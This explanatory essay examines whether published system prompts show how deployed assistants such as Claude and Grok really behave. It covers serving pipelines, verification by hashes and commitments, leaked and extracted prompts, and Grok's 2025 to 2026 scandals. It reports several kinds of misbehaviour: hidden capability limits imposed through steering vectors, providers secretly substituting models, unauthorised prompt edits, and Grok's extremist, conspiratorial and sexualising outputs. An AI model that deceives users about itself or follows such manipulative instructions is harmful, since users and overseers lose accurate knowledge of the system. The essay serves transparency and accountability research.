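# Do published system prompts show how a deployed AI model really behaves?

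## What is a system prompt, and what would a reader of a published one need to know?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before a conversation with its AI model. The model processes it before the user's first message, and the user usually doesn't see it. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way developers turn a general-purpose language model into a particular product. The system prompt sets the assistant's persona, which subjects it should discuss or refuse, and whose interests come first. The same model can be a patient tutor under one system prompt and a sales clerk under another.

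Users have reason to care what a system prompt contains. Lin and colleagues reviewed 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products and found that roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against the user, such as an order never to admit to being an AI language model. Most companies keep their prompts confidential, though some publish them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes how policymakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to treat prompts as something they can inspect and constrain. Many steps come between a published prompt and the answer a user sees, and how useful the prompt is to a reader depends on those steps.

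### From a question to an answer

Suppose a parent opens the app for Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, and asks, with web search off, how much ibuprofen to give a four-year-old. The provider (the company that runs the model and answers requests, whether or not it trained the model) uses software to combine the question with other text, and the model continues the combined text with an answer.

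Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt that the company published on 9 November for one of its models, covers a parent's question about a child's medicine dose. When web search is unavailable, Claude should give no dose from memory and should point the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A reader of the prompt can therefore expect the answer in that situation to contain no number.

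The model also needs a written description of each tool it can use. A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a file editor, and the description covers what the tool does and what input it takes. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when developers use Claude through its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. The model therefore receives more text than the developer wrote as a prompt.

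The model can also receive information about the user. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic mentions "user preferences" for tone and formatting, and a memory that Claude can generate from past chats. If that memory includes a note that the child weighs 16 kilograms, the note may be part of the model's input, and no public page could show it.

The provider can also add text during a conversation. The same prompt lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send when a classifier (a separate program that sorts messages into categories) is triggered or some other condition is met. Anthropic adds the one for long conversations to the end of the user's message. The list names the reminders and warnings but does not give their wording.

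All this text goes to a model, but it may not be the one the parent picked. Automatically choosing among models is called routing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus, describes classifiers for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When one is triggered in the app, an Opus model answers instead and the user is notified; the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the available models depend on the user's plan, and ChatGPT may continue with another model after the user reaches a limit. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's Nick Turley explained that a test of safety routing could switch models message by message. Because Anthropic publishes a separate prompt for each model, switching models can also change the prompt.

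The chosen model uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to turn the assembled text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This picking, called sampling, usually involves some randomness, which is why the same question can get two different answers. The provider can store each weight in 16 bits or round it to 8 or 4, which costs less to run and slightly changes the arithmetic. It can also limit how much hidden reasoning the model does before it replies. A filter may then stop an answer before the parent sees it.

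The serving configuration is everything in this chain besides the weights and the prompt: numerical precision, sampling settings, routing, filters, tools, and text added mid-conversation. A published prompt covers only a small part of the chain.

| Part of the path | Does a published system prompt show it? |
|---|---|
| Core system prompt | Yes, if this chat uses the published version |
| Tool descriptions | Only if the provider includes them |
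| Memory and user preferences | No; at most a mention that they exist |
| Text added mid-conversation | At most a mention |
| Routing between models | At most a mention |
| Weights | No; only the model's name |
| Precision, sampling, reasoning budget | No |
| Output filters | No |

The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how a developer can change a model's behaviour in the lower rows. In the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic announced that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, in ways users would not see. It said it would do this through changes to the prompt, steering vectors (patterns added to the model's internal numbers as it computes) and light fine-tuning, which adjusts or adds a small number of weights. Anthropic put the share of affected traffic at about 0.03%,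 as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After an outcry the company apologised, and within two days of the launch it had replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to an Opus model. A steering vector is not text, so even an accurate published prompt could not have included it. Outsiders learned of the limits because Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card.

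Anyone can download a model with open weights, run a copy and compare it with the deployed model. Most of the best-known commercial assistants run on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A customer using such a model's API cannot verify which model, precision, hidden prompt or reasoning budget the provider used, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, which proposes a way to prove these details mathematically.

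### Six claims that a reader might want to make

Someone who finds a provider's prompt on a website may draw any of six conclusions from it, and each can be false even if the other five are true.

1. The prompt is authentic, meaning that the published words are the ones the provider really uses. A shop's assistant runs on "recommend our own brand first" while the website shows "recommend the best product", and since the shop's own brand happens to be the best, its conduct gives nothing away.
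2. It is complete. A provider publishes its core instructions word for word and leaves out three pages on how to use the calendar tool.
3. It is current. A provider rewrites a sentence on Tuesday and updates the public page on Friday.
4. It is the same for all users. Nine people in ten get the published prompt, and the tenth is in a trial of a version that asks for shorter answers.
5. It runs on the stated model and configuration. Every user gets the exact published text, but at busy hours a smaller model answers under the larger one's name.
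6. It predicts behaviour. Everything on the page is accurate, and the model gives the parent a dose from memory anyway.

In practice a failure of one of the first five will often damage the sixth as well, though not always, as the shop shows.

Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and does not publish the others. A user who switches on web search therefore gets an unpublished version. It is harder to establish how much text is missing. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five published Claude prompts with leaked texts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked texts averaged 20,215, with most of the leaked text devoted to tools and procedures. They could not verify that the leaked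 texts were faithful. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that the model described detailed rules for a tool that the published prompt never mentions, and attributed them to blocks that Anthropic adds for each feature. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

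Users have also disputed the claim about the stated model. In August 2026, ChatGPT users complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), that a small model was answering while the interface still displayed the name of the larger one they had selected. One of them cited an internal field that read "gpt-5.5-mini". Someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff replied that account activity can temporarily limit access to certain models, but declined to describe the checks involved. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* mentions notices and greyed-out options in such cases, which is not what these users reported seeing. These few complaints don't show how often this happened or whether the wrong label was a bug.

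### Verifying a text and predicting conduct

Five of the six claims are about what the provider runs. The sixth, prediction, is about what the model then does, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

Neumann and colleagues distinguish two assumptions behind regulating AI through system prompts. The first is that reading the instructions reveals what the system is *intended* to do, and the second is that writing a constraint into them makes the system act accordingly. Their review of 287 papers found support for the second assumption under some conditions (for instance, explicit statements of values can reduce unsafe outputs). But they also found studies in which models remained unsafe despite explicit safety instructions, and they warn of a "false sense of control".

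Even perfect proof that the ibuprofen passage was in the prompt would not show whether the model obeys it. A tester who asks the ibuprofen question a thousand times can estimate how often the model gives a dose without reading the prompt. But the tester cannot know whether the estimate will still apply next week, because the provider may have changed the prompt or the model by then. This is probably the best practical argument for verification, which can show that the system now answering is the one people tested, though it does not predict anything by itself. A published prompt also has some value even where the model departs from it, because it states what the company intends, and users can hold the company to that.

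### Four reasons for a mismatch

When the published prompt and the running system differ, the cause matters, because it determines which checks have a chance of working.

The mildest reason a published prompt might differ from the one in use is an honest mistake. Someone forgets to update the website, or a bug loads last month's file. The provider would be glad to hear about it.

An employee with access to the servers can edit the running prompt without review, making the company's published text inaccurate without the company having decided to change anything. xAI gave this explanation in May 2025 for an episode with its chatbot Grok. In such a case, the company and the person checking both want the published text to be accurate, but the employee may not.

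A provider may also cut costs with the substitutions Song lists: a smaller model under heavy load, weights rounded to fewer bits, skipped layers of computation, a shortened conversation history, a cheaper system prompt, less reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar earlier question. If the provider makes such substitutions only occasionally, a customer cannot detect them from the visible text. A check that makes cheating as expensive as honest service removes the financial reason to cheat.

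The hardest case is deliberate deception, where the provider wants outsiders to believe something false about the system, knows how they will check, and is willing to spend resources to pass their checks. Song's security analysis assumes such a provider, which holds all the weights, keys and user data and may choose its settings maliciously.

One simple safeguard is a program on the provider's servers that compares the running prompt with the public page every hour and raises an alarm if they differ. It works very well against honest mistakes, and it works against an insider who cannot edit the program or silence the alarm. It does little about cost-cutting, because switching to a smaller model leaves the prompt unchanged. Even if a provider truthfully says it runs this check, the check gives no protection against deception by the provider, which controls the program and can make it report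 anything.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most of the stronger proposals rely on a few cryptographic tools, and one short prompt is enough to explain them. Suppose a shop's assistant has this system prompt: "Recommend the cheapest suitable product."

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string. If somebody changes "cheapest" to "priciest", the new string looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to create another text with the same fingerprint. If the shop publishes the hash, a customer who gets a copy of the prompt can hash that copy and compare the two strings to see whether even one character of the prompt differs.

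A digital signature also shows who published the prompt. The shop keeps a secret key, publishes a matching public key, and uses the secret key to sign the prompt's hash. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, which lets readers detect a fake prompt page put up by an impostor. But the shop can still sign a false statement. Song notes a similar problem with signed receipts for AI answers, where the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

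A commitment lets the shop bind itself to a prompt that it wants to keep secret. A plain hash is not quite enough for this, because a rival could guess likely prompts, hash each one and look for a match. So the shop picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the prompt *p*, and publishes

*c* = H(*r*, *p*),

where H is the hash function. The value *c* reveals nothing useful about the prompt. Later the shop can disclose *r* and *p* to the public or to an auditor, who recomputes *c*; the shop cannot pass off a different prompt as the one it had chosen. The same idea stretches to much more than a prompt. Song's design has the provider commit to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together.

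None of these tools shows that a text is in use. The shop can publish the "cheapest" prompt with its hash, sign both, and load the "priciest" prompt onto its servers. Customers who recompute the hash will still get a match, because the calculation uses only the published file. Closing that gap requires tying the hash to the computation that produced a particular answer, through a processor that reports which software it has loaded (attestation), a mathematical proof, or an inspector with access to the machines. A dated hash alone does have one use against a dishonest shop. If a court later obtains the server's files and records for that day, the shop cannot claim that it had published the "priciest" prompt.

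## Who publishes system prompts, and how much of the running prompt do they show?

A hash can show whether two copies of a prompt match, but most providers publish no prompt to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices, including whether they disclose their system prompts. In November 2025 it credited two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, with doing so. It recorded no transparency about the prompts of the most advanced systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

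Some of those six release their models' weights. Whoever hosts an open-weight model chooses its system prompt, so downloading DeepSeek's model doesn't show a programmer what instructions DeepSeek gives it in its own app. In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did not disclose the prompts of the services they host themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, keeps the indicator and praises Anthropic for continuing to publish its prompts. Its summary of each company's progress credits no other company with this. The grades don't show which companies publish their prompts, because prompt disclosure is one of ten indicators in the information sharing category. xAI got a D in that category, the same as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-.

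The pattern is almost the reverse for coding tools. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes from the instructions that OpenAI ships with its coding agent Codex, including one never to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. The French company Mistral released the source code of its coding agent, Vibe, in December 2025, with the main prompts in separate, readable files. Anthropic leaves the prompt for its coding tool, Claude Code, off its public page. So whether a company publishes its prompts often depends on the product.

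| Company | Prompt of its chat assistant | Other prompts | Promise about updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes the core prompt, with dated versions | Does not publish those of Claude Code or Cowork | To log changes |
| xAI | Publishes on GitHub; unclear how current | Publishes those of some features on X, and text it adds for API users | To update regularly |
| OpenAI | Does not publish | Publishes Codex instructions | None known |
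| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Did not publish as of November 2025 | None that the Future of Life Institute credits | None known |
| Mistral | Not in the 2025 indicator | Publishes those of Vibe | None known |

### Anthropic's page

Anthropic shared a full system prompt as a one-off in March 2024, when it released Claude 3. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company began publishing prompts regularly in August 2024 and committed to logging its changes. Two years later, its page had 29 dated prompts for 17 models, and the oldest prompt was from July 2024. No other large developer seems to have a comparable public record for a chat assistant.

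Anthropic's page contains what the company describes as the "core" prompts of the Claude website and mobile apps, without the text it adds for particular tools and features. Willison points out that the page also has nothing for Claude Code or for Cowork, an app in which Claude carries out office tasks. Anthropic sets no deadline for updating the page after it changes the running prompt.

The page doesn't cover the API either. Companies that build products on Claude write their own prompts, so their customers can learn very little from the public page. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the website's prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt.

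AI companies may also add hidden text to API customers' prompts. In August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without supplying a system prompt, and it answered correctly. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the right date in French. The weights can't contain today's date, so OpenAI must have been adding it to the prompt. Willison wanted OpenAI to document the added text because he thought developers should know everything that goes into the model.

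The best feature of Anthropic's page is its history, which includes three versions of the Opus 5 prompt, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The previous section's example, the rule about children's medicine, first appears in the October version. Anthropic also added rules for questions about politicians in October, and in November it added guidance for helping someone decide how to vote. A researcher who tested the model in August and again in November can see that the instructions changed in between.

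In August, Anthropic still said on its index page that recent models have one entry each because each model name now refers to a single fixed snapshot. Anthropic added two more prompts for Opus 5 after that. A company can rewrite a model's instructions without changing its weights, so readers need both the model name and the date to identify a prompt.

Outsiders also keep copies. Willison runs a program that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and stores the prompts in a public repository, where anyone can see which words changed between versions. Willison reconstructed the older part of that history from past prompts on Anthropic's site, using the dates Anthropic had assigned, so the repository is an independent record only for the period since the daily copying began.

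### How much of the Claude Opus 5 prompt is public?

The Opus 5 prompt that Anthropic published in July is about 21,900 characters long. People who got the model to repeat its hidden instructions have posted much longer texts, one of about 135,000 characters and another of about 200,000. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed either.

The published prompt is about 16% of the whole if the shorter extraction is accurate, and about 11% if the longer one is. Patsakis and colleagues found a similar average for five other Claude prompts, whose published versions had about 15% as many words as the leaked ones. The November version has about 27,000 characters, almost a quarter more than July's, but comparing it with earlier extractions would overstate how much of the running prompt it shows.

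The two extractions could differ even if both people reported them honestly. The full text varies with the features a user has switched on, so its length can differ between users of the same model on the same day. One copy may also be incomplete, or the model may have made part of it up. The full prompt seems to keep growing. Penligent, a security company, reports that an extraction of the newer Fable 5.1 prompt in September 2026 ran to more than 270,000 characters.

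Most of the missing text seems to concern tools and features. The clearest descriptions come from Fable 5.1, which runs in the same apps as Opus 5. When Willison asked that model about its instructions, it listed several kinds of text that Anthropic adds after the core prompt:

- rules for searching the web and citing what it finds
- notes on the memory system, and tools for looking through past chats
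- instructions for creating files and "artifacts" (documents or small programs that appear beside the chat)
- rules about when Claude may end a conversation.

Some of this material would interest an ordinary user. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared extracted prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found changes to the rules on what Claude may remember about a person's finances. Both versions treat income, debts and savings balances as sensitive. The newer one adds that recurring payments such as rent or a mortgage don't count as sensitive financial details, so Claude may store them. The published Opus 5 prompt has no such passage.

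Breunig also found that the rule for web searches had changed from specific numbers, such as one search for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research, to a general instruction to use as many searches as a good answer needs. Such a change could affect how thoroughly Claude checks an answer, but Anthropic's public history would not record it.

Two matches with published text give some reason to trust these extracted prompts. The extracted Fable 5.1 prompt contains, word for word, the published ban on saying "genuinely" and "honestly". Breunig and Willison also both noticed that Anthropic had dropped the same set of rules about encouraging people to keep chatting, though one worked from leaked text and the other from Anthropic's page. But these matches prove little about the unpublished parts, because anyone inventing a leak could copy in the published text.

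A gap in the published text can also mislead careful readers. The published prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and Anthropic removed that passage from the 5.1 version. But the list that the model gave Willison still includes rules for ending conversations, which now call for several attempts to redirect the user before a warning. If the model's account is right, Anthropic had moved the rule out of the text it publishes, and someone comparing the two published prompts would wrongly conclude that Claude no longer ends conversations.

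Length doesn't measure importance. "Never give a child's dose from memory" is shorter than the description of a calendar tool, but it matters more. The published 11% to 16% probably covers well over that share of what a reader would want to know about Claude's values and manners, but it covers much less about searching, remembering and acting through tools, which is a growing part of what these assistants do.

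### xAI's repository

xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where every change to a file leaves a dated entry. The company began in May 2025, after a change to Grok's prompt caused a public scandal, and according to the Future of Life Institute it promised regular updates.

xAI discloses more than Anthropic in one respect. The Future of Life Institute recorded that by November 2025 the repository held the prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok account that answers people on the social network X, and the Grok Explain feature on X. It also held text that xAI adds in front of requests from API customers. xAI released all of it under a licence that lets others reuse it. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry from around May 2026, also mentions a prompt for summarising the results of long searches.

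The published Grok files are templates. A template has slots that software fills in for each conversation, such as the date, and may have passages that the software includes only under certain conditions. A reader would need to know what the software put in the slots to know the exact text Grok received in one conversation. Anthropic's published prompts also have a slot for the current date.

The repository can show changes quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces edits to the prompt of the "Ask Grok" function over one week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar line, and on 15 July it added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or the company.

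xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on a sentence in its prompt, but Willison could not find that sentence anywhere in the history of the published prompts. At the time, xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison recommended updating the repository automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

It is unclear how current xAI's repository is. The Future of Life Institute described xAI in November 2025 as regularly releasing its prompts, but in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. Perhaps xAI had fallen behind by then, or perhaps Willison did not count it as a major lab. GitHub shows the date of the latest change, but an old date could mean either that xAI hasn't changed the running prompt since or that it has stopped copying changes to the repository.

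### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues also asked what users think of system prompts. They first collected 1,309 prompts from nine public sources, up to July 2025, to see what they contain. Only 13 came from Anthropic's or xAI's official pages. Most of the rest (1,107) were instructions for custom versions of ChatGPT, which the researchers took from a community archive.

They read 41 of the prompts line by line, then used software to group the contents of the full set, and arrived at seven topics:

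- the AI's role and identity
- its abilities and areas of expertise
- its style of communication
- safety and legal compliance
- its values
- the quality of its answers
- deployment and operation, which includes the tools it can use.

The last of these appeared in over 40% of the prompts for general-purpose products but only a little over 20% of those for single-purpose products. It is also the topic Anthropic's public page covers worst.

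The second part was a survey of 109 people. The researchers explained system prompts using real examples from Anthropic and xAI. Participants divided 100 points among ten possible benefits and another 100 among ten risks. Each participant then considered three topics, chose the values that mattered most for each from a list of 13, and said how comfortable they were with sample instructions. Participants later said what they wanted to know about system prompts and what they wanted to control.

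They overwhelmingly wanted transparency, and their top priorities included privacy and freedom from bias. They also wanted some control over the prompts, but how much and what kind depended on which aspect of the system's behaviour the prompts affected.

This is decent evidence that people object to hidden instructions once they learn about them, but weaker evidence about what they would do with the text. Saying yes to transparency takes a survey participant no effort, and few people are likely to read a 27,000-character prompt before asking a model about ibuprofen. In practice, most users will depend on a small number of people who read the prompts and write about them.

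### Should companies publish?

The first argument for publishing is public scrutiny. When Anthropic released the Fable 5.1 prompt, Willison noticed a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, and connected it with a lawsuit that music publishers had brought against the company days earlier. Breunig was more interested in Anthropic's removal of instructions that stopped Claude from encouraging people to keep talking to it. Breunig gave two possible explanations, a charitable one that the rule made conversations end too abruptly and a less charitable one that people were using the product less.

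Nobody can tell from the text which explanation is right, so publication invites speculation about motives. But without publication, nobody outside the company would know there was anything to ask about. Anthropic could prevent much of the speculation with little effort by adding a sentence to explain each important change.

Publishing system prompts also creates a record of how they change. Neumann and colleagues cite Anthropic's rules on fiction, which went within months from allowing some sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic sexual or violent writing. A novelist whose assistant suddenly refused to continue a chapter could find the reason in that record. The record is limited, however, because a rule that disappears from one part of a prompt, as the rule about ending conversations did, may only have moved to another part.

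Publishing a system prompt also makes a company easier to hold accountable. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the company left Grok's prompt unprotected because it wanted users to be able to read the instructions it gives the model. Willison reproduced the post, which Babuschkin later deleted. A company that says this and promises regular updates gives its critics a standard to judge it by. Willison could criticise xAI for the missing sentence because xAI had published a history in which it should have appeared. The promise was voluntary, and xAI suffered little more than embarrassment, but no one could have made the same criticism of a provider that publishes nothing.

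Companies also have reasons for secrecy, and Neumann and colleagues accept that some are legitimate. A user who knows the exact wording of a safety rule may find it easier to get around. Knowing what the model has been told to trust may also help someone plan a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the model will read. A prompt can also be worth money. For example, OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which tutors students without doing their homework for them, largely out of written instructions.

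The usual reply is that prompts leak anyway. context-awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* describes a community archive that has about 70,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub and contains prompts extracted from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models. Willison asked ChatGPT for the study mode prompt in several ways and got the same text each time. A rival or an attacker can do this too, so secrecy mostly keeps the text from people who wouldn't think of trying. Extracted copies may contain errors. An attacker can still test whether a trick works, but an ordinary reader has no easy way to check whether a leaked sentence is accurate.

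This reply seems fairly strong on trade secrets. OpenAI and Mistral already publish the prompts of their coding agents, in a highly competitive market, and xAI lets others reuse its prompts. Companies probably wouldn't give these prompts away if instructions were their main advantage over rivals.

Whether the risk of misuse justifies withholding part of a prompt depends on the text. Anthropic publishes its rules on weapons, malicious code and child safety in some detail, so it evidently thinks the risk is acceptable there. It withholds the wording of its mid-conversation reminders. In the same prompt, it warns Claude that users may add text to their own messages and pretend it comes from Anthropic. A plausible reason for withholding the reminders is that someone who knew their exact wording could write a better fake. Anthropic doesn't give this reason, and it would not be a reason to withhold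 the rules about remembering rent payments or searching the web.

So secrecy is much easier to justify for a few specific passages than for whole prompts. A provider could publish the rest, mark each omission, and describe in general terms what the missing passage does. It could also show the full text to a regulator. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, which the Future of Life Institute quotes beside its indicator, are already asked to include the system prompt in their report on a model.

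## Does the published prompt explain how the model behaves?

A regulator with the full text of a prompt still has to work out how much of the model's behaviour comes from it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, provides the most evidence. It has failed publicly several times, xAI has usually named a cause, and since May 2025 outsiders have been able to compare xAI's explanations with the prompts in its repository. In three scandals of 2025, a few sentences of hidden text seem to have changed what Grok wrote, but the sentences xAI blamed were not in any prompt it had published.

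### Grok and the missing critics, February 2025

In late February 2025, about a week after Grok 3's release, people on X found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Grok often searches the web and X before it answers, so someone who asked it about misinformation could get an answer written without the sources most critical of the two men.

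Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee for editing the prompt without asking anyone, and said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after people complained. Babuschkin thought this showed that letting users see the prompt worked.

That seems right but incomplete. The cause was in the prompt, and people found it there. But xAI had no public repository yet, so they read the prompt by getting Grok to repeat its instructions, which included the employee's addition. If xAI had relied on a web page that staff updated by hand, an employee who skipped the review would probably not have updated the page either.

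Grok's answers may not have fully returned to normal. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer criticised Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities. Babuschkin answered "Good point" to a call for openness about such methods. This is weak evidence of a hidden intervention, because Grok draws on live posts and its answers can change without any action by xAI.

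### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions on X. One person had asked about a picture of a dog. Another, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

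xAI took more than a day to explain. In the statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that someone had made to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not reveal what had happened to the people responsible.

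A day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, xAI attributed these answers to the same modification, but The Decoder reported that the company had not clarified the connection. A text that Grok gave as its temporary prompt called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder guessed that Grok had applied that attitude to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. If so, the prompt would help to explain the answers afterwards, but few people reading an instruction about South Africa would have predicted them.

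The prompt was again the cause, and again no published copy existed. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. As in February, a published copy would probably not have included the edit. Grok's behavior revealed the edit within hours, but a subtler instruction that affected one question in a thousand might have stayed in place for weeks.

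### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

The repository existed by July, and at first it seemed to work as intended. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated its public instructions over the 4 July weekend and told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. People noticed, and on the morning of 8 July Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described complaints about another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. That same day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness within about a day, and Willison's best guess on 10 July was that these public lines had caused the problem.

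xAI then gave a different explanation. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers had updated an "upstream code path" for the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Upstream code runs before the model and helps to assemble its input. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted posts by X users, and it stayed live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

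xAI blamed a fault in its code, but that code caused the problem by adding text to the model's input. The added text included the sentence about offending politically correct people that Willison could not find in the repository's history. If xAI's account is right, a careful reader of the repository would have been suspicious of Grok for roughly the right reason, but would have blamed a sentence that wasn't responsible.

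The timing partly supports xAI's account. The line about political incorrectness had been in the public prompt since the weekend, but the worst posts came during the 16 hours after the update. xAI also restored a similar line within days, apparently without another outburst on that scale. However, it had released Grok 4 in the meantime, so both the prompt and the model differed between the two weeks. Both sets of instructions were active on 8 July, and they pushed Grok in the same direction. To separate their effects, someone would have to run that day's model with each set alone and then with both. xAI wrote that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, but it published no results that an outsider could check.

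Neither explanation accounts for why the model was so easily influenced. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it naive to blame the prompt alone, because such a small edit doesn't make other companies' models behave like Nazis. Bicking's view fits the evidence well. The instructions probably triggered the posts, but how far a model takes such instructions depends on its training, which the repository doesn't cover.

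When people later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the episode. xAI then added a rule to the prompt that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity. The text that caused the problem was on other people's web pages, so a reader of the published prompt could have learned of the problem only after xAI added the rule.

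### Forty-one questions under old prompts

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes an experiment that the New York Times ran using the repository. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API. They repeated the questions under the different system prompts that xAI had published over the preceding months, which let them change the prompt while keeping the rest of the set-up more or less the same.

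Grok's answers changed a lot with its prompt. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July instruction to be politically incorrect, it answered that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions.

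But the answers moved in both directions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and the role of government, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Someone who read the new prompt would have guessed the overall direction correctly but been wrong on about a third of the questions.

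This experiment is the best evidence in the Grok cases that published prompts affect behaviour, because it doesn't rely on xAI's account. But it used only 41 questions, and the reporters could test only the texts xAI had released, so it can't show what the old instructions of 8 July did. xAI also adds its own text to API requests, which may have influenced every answer.

The main prompts don't cover every version of Grok, either. In August 2025, Grok's website exposed the instructions for several personas, including a romantic anime character and a therapist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one persona was explicitly instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a secret global cabal controls the world. Readers of the main prompt, in which xAI asks for truth-seeking, couldn't have inferred that instruction.

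### Grok in 2026

In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the resulting images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% of the images it studied, or just over three million, sexualised men, women or children (cited in The New York Times, 2026).

xAI's published safety rules for Grok forbade any help with the sexual exploitation of children and overrode all other instructions. But Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that the same rules directed Grok to assume good intent and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argues that this definition may have led Grok not to apply the prohibition to requests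 containing those words. The argument is plausible, though Salvaggio reports no test of it.

A critic who read the rules in November could have objected to that passage before the scandal. But the passage doesn't explain the images of adults, and nothing in it would have warned a reader about the product decisions that let Grok edit a stranger's photograph and post the result in public. Salvaggio points to other ways a company can intervene, such as using software to rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it, or filters to check the finished picture. Grok had a filter that could recognise explicit images, but xAI used it to put a warning over them instead of blocking them.

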